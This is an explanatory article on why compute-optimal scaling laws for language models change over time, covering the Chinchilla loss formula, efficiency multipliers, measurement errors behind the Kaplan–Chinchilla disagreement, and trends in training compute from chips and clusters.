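# Why compute-optimal scaling laws for language models change over time

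## What a compute-optimal scaling law says and which parts of it can change

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it processes and the amount of computation. A compute-optimal scaling law gives the model size and amount of text that produce the most accurate model for a fixed amount of computation. Developers use it to plan training runs. The best-known one dates from 2022 and is named after Chinchilla, a model trained to test it. People usually remember it as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text for every parameter in the model.

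Researchers derive a compute-optimal scaling law by training a few hundred models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The fitted numbers depend on the training methods, the training text and the way compute was counted at the time, and all three have changed since 2022. Anyone using the law for a later year has to work out which numbers to replace and how each replacement changes the recommended balance between model size and amount of training text.

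### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model has a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next token of a text. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

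Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. The scale depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their law also depend on the tokenizer and "do not have a fundamental meaning". A figure such as 20 tokens per parameter is comparable only between models that split text in much the same way. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) addresses this by measuring data in bytes and fitting the best amount of data as a function of both compute and how tightly the tokenizer compresses text.

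Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. This estimate holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

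### The loss formula and the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods of analysis was to fit this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which scaling cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

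Now fix the compute. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must equal C/(6N). A larger model has a smaller size penalty, but the developer can afford fewer tokens for it, so the data penalty rises. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance point:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The left side is the loss that a 1% larger model would save (per 1%), and the right side is the loss that 1% more tokens would save. Both cost the same 1% of compute, so at the best split they must be worth the same. Solving for N and D gives

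N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents cross over: β governs the growth of the model and α the growth of the data. If the data penalty shrinks quickly (a large β), a modest increase in tokens is enough to keep it in balance, and most of a larger budget goes into size. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the loss makes both penalties fall at the same rate:

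L = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

with K a constant built from A, B, α and β. This last line is what most people mean by the scaling curve. The part above E is the excess loss.

The coefficients usually used today come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refit the law after finding that the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 did not fit their own data. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues had to plan for, N·D = 10²³, G is about 0.12, and the exponent on compute for model size is 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.513. The best model has about 74 billion parameters and trains on 1.36 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.973, of which the size penalty makes up 0.080 and the data penalty 0.076.

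Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model that had the same compute budget but used 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did uniformly better across a large range of tests. According to the refitted formula, Gopher was trained on too few tokens for its size. Its data penalty is 0.132 and its size penalty is only 0.050, and a run that balanced the two well would have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

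Small departures from the optimum do much less harm than that. A model half the recommended size, trained on twice the tokens, has an excess loss only 3% higher, the same effect as losing about 16% of the compute. This leaves developers room to pick a different size for other reasons.

With these coefficients, the excess loss falls as C to the power −0.178. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and halving it takes nearly 50 times the compute. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an exponent describes one family of models over the range in which it was measured, so an extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond that range. Along the curve, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters only slightly, from 18.4 to 17.3. Even that drop may not be real, because the exponent for model size is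 0.513 with a standard error of 0.02, and the ratio would rise with compute if the exponent were below 0.5.

The Chinchilla form assumes that the two penalties are separate and can be added. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula in which the effects of N and D interact. *Skaling* (2026) returns to such an interaction and reports smaller errors than the Chinchilla form in most of its comparisons. On one full grid of runs, it cut the error by about two thirds when extrapolating to larger models, but the two forms had nearly equal errors at the farthest extrapolation. The simple sum is still the standard form and is accurate enough to reason with, but some apparent changes over time could come from fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

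### Multipliers on parameters and tokens

Suppose someone finds a better way to train, so that each token does the work of two. The simplest way to write this is to replace D in the loss formula by g_D·D, with g_D = 2. An improvement that makes each parameter worth more replaces N by g_N·N in the same way:

L = E + A/(g_N·N)^α + B/(g_D·D)^β

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, based their estimates on this idea, with "effective" parameters and "effective" data that grow exponentially over time. Growth rates of this kind add because the accumulated factors multiply.

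Call the effective quantities N′ = g_N·N and D′ = g_D·D. The loss formula in N′ and D′ is exactly the old one. The budget constraint, though, has become N′·D′ = g_N·g_D·C/6. So the developer reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with g_N·g_D times as much compute, and this holds at every budget. Dividing N′ and D′ by their multipliers then gives the real model and the real number of tokens:

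N_opt changes by the factor g_D^(β/(α+β)) / g_N^(α/(α+β))

D_opt changes by the inverse of that factor

With the refitted exponents, doubling g_D multiplies the best model size by 1.43 and the number of training tokens by 0.70, which halves the tokens per parameter. This happens because the data penalty has shrunk, so compute that would have gone to reducing it further does more good when used for a larger model. Doubling g_N has the opposite effect, multiplying the best model size by 0.71 and the number of tokens by 1.40. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the three doublings compare as follows.

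| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 | 1.973 |
| Twice the compute | 105 billion | 1.90 trillion | 18 | 1.955 |
| g_D = 2 | 105 billion | 0.95 trillion | 9 | 1.955 |
| g_N = 2 | 53 billion | 1.90 trillion | 36 | 1.955 |

All three changes lead to the same loss, but the recommended ratio ranges from 9 to 36. A forecaster needs only the product g_N·g_D to predict how good models will be, but needs both multipliers separately to predict how large models will be or how much text they will need. The separate multipliers are much harder to determine.

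Some recent experiments separate them. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters based on its errors. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits one law to several optimizers, with shared exponents and two multipliers per optimizer, equivalent to g_N and g_D. The parameter multipliers stayed near 1, and the gains came mostly through the data multipliers. The shared law also extrapolated more than twice as accurately as separate fits for each optimizer, which is decent evidence that multipliers are the right way to describe this kind of change. By the arithmetic above, better optimizers should favour somewhat larger models trained on fewer tokens.

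*JTok* (2026) describes the opposite kind of change. Its design adds parameters that the model looks up by token, which increases capacity with little extra computation. The paper's analysis treats this as a larger effective parameter count and leaves the data term and the main form of the compute formula unchanged.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The product g_N·g_D is a special case of a more general measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked progress in image recognition by asking how much compute a network needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, and found that the amount had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned that style of comparison into a procedure:

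1. Train a model optimally with compute C and without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train one optimally with the same C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach the improved performance, again trained optimally.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Effective compute is the compute spent multiplied by this gain. A run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP with a gain of 2 has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

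That procedure assumes the developer uses the optimal split between parameters and data. If g_D doubles and the developer keeps the old 74 billion parameters, the realised gain is about 1.9 instead of 2, a negligible difference. If g_D has grown tenfold over some years and the developer still uses the old split, the gain is only about 6.2 instead of 10. The loss from an out-of-date ratio therefore grows as improvements accumulate.

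A compute-equivalent gain is also measured against a reference method, and the choice of reference can change both the size of the gain and how fast it grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give an example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Measured against the LSTM, the type of network that language modelling relied on before the Transformer, the estimated gain of these models grows by about 63% a year as training budgets rise. Measured against dense Transformers, it is a constant factor of 2. Both estimates are valid, but only the second is useful for a scaling law that describes dense Transformers.

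Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also fits the concept poorly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, notes in a newsletter post that distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing level of capability without making higher levels reachable at the largest compute budget anyone has used. A gain measured on distilled models therefore does not carry over to frontier models.

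### Five places where change can enter

The optimum changes over time only when at least one of five things changes: the compute available, the coefficients and exponents, the cost formula, a constraint on N or D, or the goal. Distinguishing them matters because "training got twice as efficient" could describe a change in any of the first three, and each would change the recommended model differently.

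Cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the available compute, C, but don't change the formula. Model size and training tokens both grow by roughly the square root of the increase, so the ratio between them stays about the same. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) separates the abstract compute in the law from the time, power and hardware needed to supply it. On that reading, a better chip only makes a given C easier to reach.

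**The coefficients and exponents.** The multipliers from the previous pages change the coefficients, since g_N divides A by g_N^α and g_D divides B by g_D^β. On a plot of log excess loss against log compute, they shift the line sideways without changing its slope. A change in α or β tilts the line, so the compute-equivalent gain varies with compute. If the new method's compute exponent is 10% steeper, its gain grows by a factor of about 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute. A tilt also alters how the best split grows, because the exponents for N_opt and D_opt depend on α and β. A change in E doesn't tilt the line. It also leaves the split unchanged, because E drops out of the derivative, but lowering E can take the loss below anything the old method could reach with any amount of compute.

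*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives the conventional view that changes of architecture generally affect only the constants rather than the exponents. To show how large a gain can come from a constant alone, it cites Muon, a recent optimizer that is about 40% more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW across scales. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and argues that both exponents are fixed at one third. If so, N and D grow exactly as the square root of compute, excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), and the optimal number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)³, which depends only on the coefficients. The refitted exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are not far from a third.

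The best evidence for a change in slope comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4 (adjusted for the irreducible part), and 29 times to reach 2.5. Removing four refinements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer barely changed the slope. The optimizer may also matter. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured an exponent of 0.31 with one optimizer and 0.12 with plain gradient descent. They used random-feature regression, a simplified mathematical setting, and leave open whether the result transfers to large language models. Historical data doesn't settle whether exponents change, because versions of Ho and colleagues' model with changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well as the version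 with fixed ones.

It seems sensible to assume by default that changes within the Transformer family shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. However, the evidence for this comes partly from very small models, and a change in slope too slight to detect at 10¹⁷ FLOP could matter a lot at 10²⁵ FLOP.

**The compute formula.** If each operation per parameter per token takes half as much compute, so that training takes 3ND instead of 6ND in the old units, the effect is the same as doubling C. Other changes alter the shape of the formula. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once, because it was small for the wide models and short texts they studied. Where it isn't small, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens no longer add the same amount of compute, and the balance condition needs a correction for the difference. A gain such as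 faster low-precision arithmetic can be counted as a larger C or as less compute per operation, but not as both, because that would count it twice.

The compute-optimal model size changes when data is limited, because the derivation assumed that the developer could always get more tokens. If only 1.36 trillion tokens exist and the model trains on each of them once, a developer with ten times the compute can only use it to make the model larger. The resulting model has about 740 billion parameters and a loss of 1.929, compared with 1.921 if the developer could also add tokens. The gap widens as compute increases, because the data penalty stays at 0.076. Training on the same text repeatedly relaxes the limit but requires a different formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a penalty for models that are too large for their stock of unique text. Under that formula, the best model size eventually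 stops growing, however much compute is available.

The goal can also change. The law described so far aims for the lowest loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for that aim. A company that expects heavy use of its model may prefer a smaller one trained on more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. A company that wants good answers to hard mathematical problems may not care much about average next-token loss. Neither choice shifts or tilts the curve. The formula still predicts the loss correctly for whatever N and D the developer picks, even when the developer has a good reason not to pick the pair that minimises it.

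## Telling a real change in the law from a measurement error

When a new scaling law differs from an old one, the models or training text may have changed, or one of the measurements may be wrong. The largest revision so far, between 2020 and 2022, mostly corrected measurement errors. It makes sense to rule out error first, because a forecaster who mistakes a correction for a trend will project it into future years.

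### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that, as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens, so tokens per parameter fall to about a third. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both grow as about C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the developer should then use 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, which leaves tokens per parameter unchanged.

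The 2020 rule and the refitted Chinchilla law disagree more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues write the 2020 rule as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, it gives a model of about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, or 0.15 tokens per parameter. The refitted Chinchilla law gives 74 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter. Explaining that jump with efficiency multipliers would require each parameter to have become over 100 times more effective (g_N) in two years, which did not happen.

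Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher showed that Gopher was too big for its training data. But a comparison at one compute budget can't establish an exponent, and it doesn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 measurements favored larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues got a different result because they had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it over a run. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounted for little of the difference between the results.

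### Uncounted parameters

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model's embedding parameters are the list of numbers it stores for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these out of N because the loss then followed a single trend for models of different depths, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters.

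Whether embedding parameters are counted hardly matters for a large model, but it matters more for a small one. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the sizes of the Chinchilla models, in which a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,491·N^(1/3) embedding parameters. By that formula, embeddings add 5% to a model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters, double the size of one with 10 million, and make up more than four fifths of the total in one with 1 million. Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters to 1.5 billion.

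The omission distorts the exponent because it makes enlarging a small model look less worthwhile than it is. At 1 million counted parameters, adding 1% more raises the true total by only 0.45% but the counted compute by the full 1%. The best counted size therefore comes out too small at low compute. This distortion fades as models grow, so the best counted size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.

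To check whether this effect was large enough, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and simulated training curves for 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. They then fitted a power law to the best results using the 2020 counting method. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted Chinchilla coefficients and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

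Their method also accounts for most of an apparent threefold increase in the slope of the scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in the refitted Chinchilla law the excess loss falls as C^(−0.178). The 2020 formula had no term for the irreducible loss E, so its exponent describes the total loss. When Pearce and Song fitted that formula to the simulated curves, again without embeddings and at small scale, they got an exponent of −0.069, close to the reported −0.057.

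### Output layer, warmup and tuning

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) recreated the 2020 experiment and then corrected it in stages. It analysed over 900 training runs on two sets of web text, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. With settings close to Kaplan and colleagues', it found an exponent of 0.835 on the RefinedWeb dataset. The matching figure from 2020 is 0.88, because Kaplan and colleagues reached 0.73 only after adjusting for their large batches.

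They found three causes:

1. The output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left its cost out of their compute estimate. In the recreated experiment, this made the estimate about 10% too low for the larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest.
2. Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra tokens just to get past it. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.
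3. Every model processed about half a million tokens per update, so the small ones had time for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimizer setting separately for each model size.

The table gives the results on RefinedWeb. Its last column is the range of the best ratio over the budgets tested.

| Setup | Exponent for model size | 95% interval | Tokens per parameter |
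|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The final setup never lowers the learning rate and still reproduces the Chinchilla exponent, which is good evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. The law fitted with this setup predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's when extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, which is over 20,000 times the largest budget in the fit.

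Pearce and Song get close to 0.73 from parameter counting and small scale alone. Porian and colleagues reply that this matches only the adjusted figure, and that Pearce and Song fell short of the raw 0.88 because they missed the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to how the causes combine, since it used about a thousand times more compute. They tuned its settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias the result toward that ratio, but their own check suggests the effect is small.

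Kaplan and colleagues' errors also nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute. Long warmup and large batches made small models look worse than they were, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made them seem to use less compute than they did. Porian and colleagues' loss curves for the original and fully corrected setups therefore almost coincide. This means a law can predict loss well and still give the wrong split between parameters and tokens.

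All of these errors changed the exponent because they affected small models most. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested the effect of such errors by altering the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitting the law. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio, but the ratio still stayed constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, moved the fitted α to values from 0.20 to 0.48 and created a false trend in the ratio.

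The models' actual parameter counts are slightly uncertain too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues reported differ from those implied by the models' designs by 7% on average and by as much as 15%. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they use. But depending on the count, the ratio falls by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter with each tenfold increase in compute, so a drift of that size could come solely from how parameters are counted.

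### Two fits to the same experiments

The 2022 study contained an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, but the loss formula they published implies a much higher ratio. Its coefficients are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, where C/6 = 10²³, the formula for the best model size gives

G = (0.34 × 406.4 / (0.28 × 410.7))^(1/0.62) = 1.34

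N_opt = 1.34 × (10²³)^(0.28/0.62) = 1.34 × 2.44 × 10¹⁰ = 3.3 × 10¹⁰

D_opt = 10²³ / (3.3 × 10¹⁰) = 3.0 × 10¹²

That is 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or about 93 tokens per parameter when calculated from the unrounded figures. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the ratio to 18.

| Coefficients | α | β | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
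| Published, two decimals | 0.34 | 0.28 | 33 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, four decimals | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 |

Rounding the exponents to two decimals changes the answer from 59 to 93, because the formula raises 10²³ to a power that depends on them. Anyone who copies a scaling law from a paper should look for the unrounded values.

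Besiroglu and colleagues extracted 240 of the more than 400 data points in the 2022 results and refitted the coefficients. Taken together, their coefficients differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. Individually, A, B and α did not differ significantly, even though B rose from 411 to 2,085. The data determine a single coefficient poorly because changes in the others can offset a change in it. A difference in B between two papers is therefore almost no evidence about whether data has become more useful.

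Both fits describe the same set of experiments, so the fall from 93 to 18 is not evidence of progress. A forecaster who read it as progress would wrongly infer that each token had become about five times as valuable (g_D) between 2022 and 2024.

### What the wrong rule costs

An error in the ratio of tokens to parameters has to be very large before it wastes much compute. If the refit is right, a developer with a budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP who trained 33 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens would waste about a fifth of that budget. The 2020 rule is much further off, and the refit implies that a developer who followed it exactly at the same budget would need 6.6 times the compute to match the best split.

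Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute at 2023 levels (which they take as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP). They calculated this figure rather than measuring it. They assumed that the published Chinchilla formula was true, used it to work out the loss under each rule's split of compute between model size and data, and converted the difference into compute. Their calculation gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a factor of 14 at 6 × 10²³, because the two rules nearly agree at small budgets and diverge at larger ones.

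The estimate depends on which fit is correct. Gundlach and colleagues used the published coefficients with rounded exponents, which gives a factor of 3.7, while the refit gives 2.3. The estimate also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge is unclear for many models. Gopher, with about 1 token per parameter, was already closer to the optimum than the rule's 0.15, and on the refit a better split would have saved about half its compute. A factor of two or three therefore seems a reasonable guess for what developers gained in practice. They can gain it only once, so it doesn't belong in a yearly growth rate used for forecasting.

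### Evidence that the ratio drifts with scale

Even with the counting and tuning errors fixed, 20 tokens per parameter may not hold at every scale. An exponent near 0.5 doesn't prove that the ratio is constant. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, point out that a small difference between α and β still produces an exponent close to 0.5 but makes the ratio drift slowly. They also suggest why α and β might differ. In their simplified linear model, some informative features appear in very few training examples, and extra parameters don't help with a feature that is missing from the training data. The best split therefore shifts towards data as compute grows. It's unclear how far this applies to real language models.

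Measurements conflict on whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. *Skaling*, the August 2026 paper that adds an interaction between N and D to the Chinchilla formula, analyses two large sets of runs. One comes from Farseer, a 2025 study with 404 combinations of model size and data, up to 6.4 billion parameters. On these runs, the best ratio falls as roughly C^(−0.14) when estimated directly from the losses, without assuming a scaling formula. The interaction form gives a similar exponent of −0.11, while the Chinchilla form gives a slight rise, with an exponent of +0.03. On the paper's own 134 runs, the fitted exponents imply that the ratio rises as about C^0.07. The paper concludes that the direction of the drift depends on the data and the architecture.

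At ten times the compute of the Farseer runs, the two forms give ratios that differ by a factor of about ten. Their slopes account for only a factor of 1.4 per tenfold increase in compute, so most of the gap comes from the fitted coefficients and would exist without any drift.

The drift matters more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose the best ratio is 20 today and compute grows a thousandfold. The ratio falls to about 8 with the Farseer slope and rises to about 33 with the slope from the paper's own runs. A developer who planned for one ratio when the other was best would waste less than a fifth of their compute, if the loss curve is as flat near its optimum as it appears in the refit. But their estimate of how much text they need would be off by a factor of two.

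### Checks before accepting a change

Ideally, the old and new fits use the same text, prepared in the same way, and a shared dataset name doesn't guarantee this. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, while the AI company DeepSeek had reported 0.578. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found a higher optimal ratio of tokens to parameters than Chinchilla's and credited improvements in modelling since 2022. Porian and colleagues question that explanation because their own setup includes most of those improvements and still gives a result very close to Chinchilla's.

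Both fits should also count parameters and compute in the same way. Pearce and Song show that studies as recent as 2024 differ on whether to include embeddings, and they recommend using total parameters and total compute. The choice makes little difference if all the models have more than a billion parameters, but most scaling studies rely on smaller ones.

Training settings need tuning at each model size, because fixed settings usually suit some sizes better than others. Porian and colleagues used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for tuning and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for one set of scaling runs, though they judge in hindsight that a fourteenth of the tuning compute would have been enough. Of their setups, only the tuned one gave a loss curve that extrapolated well, so poor extrapolation may be a sign of bad tuning.

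An exponent is of little use without a confidence interval, because a small error in it grows large when the law is extrapolated. Porian and colleagues' interval on OpenWebText2 runs from 0.49 to 0.54. Extrapolated from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, that range allows the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters to rise by a third or fall by two thirds. If two studies' intervals overlap, the difference between their exponents is weak evidence that anything has changed.

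The last check is to predict a larger run's loss before training it. A formula can fit the existing runs closely and still predict larger ones poorly. On the runs made for *Skaling*, the Chinchilla form explained 99% of the variation in loss and had a typical error of 0.8% within the fitted range, but its error on three much larger runs was 5.2%. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. That confirms the loss curve but not the split between model size and data, since Kaplan and colleagues' errors left the loss curve almost unchanged. Testing the split requires training several model sizes at the same larger budget and comparing their losses to find the best size.

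## Estimating how much training compute a budget buys each year

Even with a reliable scaling law, a forecaster must estimate its main input, the training compute C. The compute a developer can afford grows every year as chips improve, budgets rise and training runs get longer. This growth usually just moves the developer further along the same scaling curve, but it changes the best split between parameters and tokens when the hardware makes one more expensive than the other.

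### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The compute in a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the highest number of operations per second that the manufacturer claims for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's own calculations. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

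Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The run then uses

C = 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The combined peak speed of the chips equals the money spent on them times their peak speed per dollar. If spending, utilisation and run length stay the same, training compute grows only as fast as peak speed per dollar.

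### How fast each factor is growing

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them. It measured performance as speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

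Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast is therefore more reliable if it averages over at least one full generation of chips. Even then the rate is uncertain, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. The prices also exclude the rest of the server, so compute per dollar of a developer's total budget may grow more slowly than chip performance per dollar.

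Clusters have grown faster than chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems, attributes most of the growth in training compute to larger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading machines has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has risen faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Two more doublings would take the record to 6 million by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million.

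Utilisation has contributed little. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with an interval that includes no growth. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* found that utilisation in large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years, and plausibly suggests that better software mostly offset the extra communication in larger clusters. Utilisation also has a ceiling, so a forecast shouldn't extend its growth for long.

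The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 frontier models that Epoch AI analysed (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| Utilisation | 1.1× |
| Run length | 1.4× |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× |

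These rows overlap, so a forecaster can't multiply them all together. Capacity, utilisation and run length multiply to about 5.1, and cost and performance per dollar multiply to about 5.2. Both are close to the measured 5, but the agreement is partly luck because the figures cover different periods. Using the 2.5-fold growth of leading supercomputers since 2019 instead of the recent single-site trend lowers the first product to 3.9.

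A fixed budget buys 1.49 times as much training compute each year. The rest of the fivefold growth in training compute comes from spending more, including on longer runs.

### Frontier runs and the world's supply of chips

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

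The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so estimates for 2026 models must rely on trends or hardware. If compute grew fivefold again in the year after Grok 4, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could supply 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the whole site ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation. This is an upper limit for a 90-day run there, since developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

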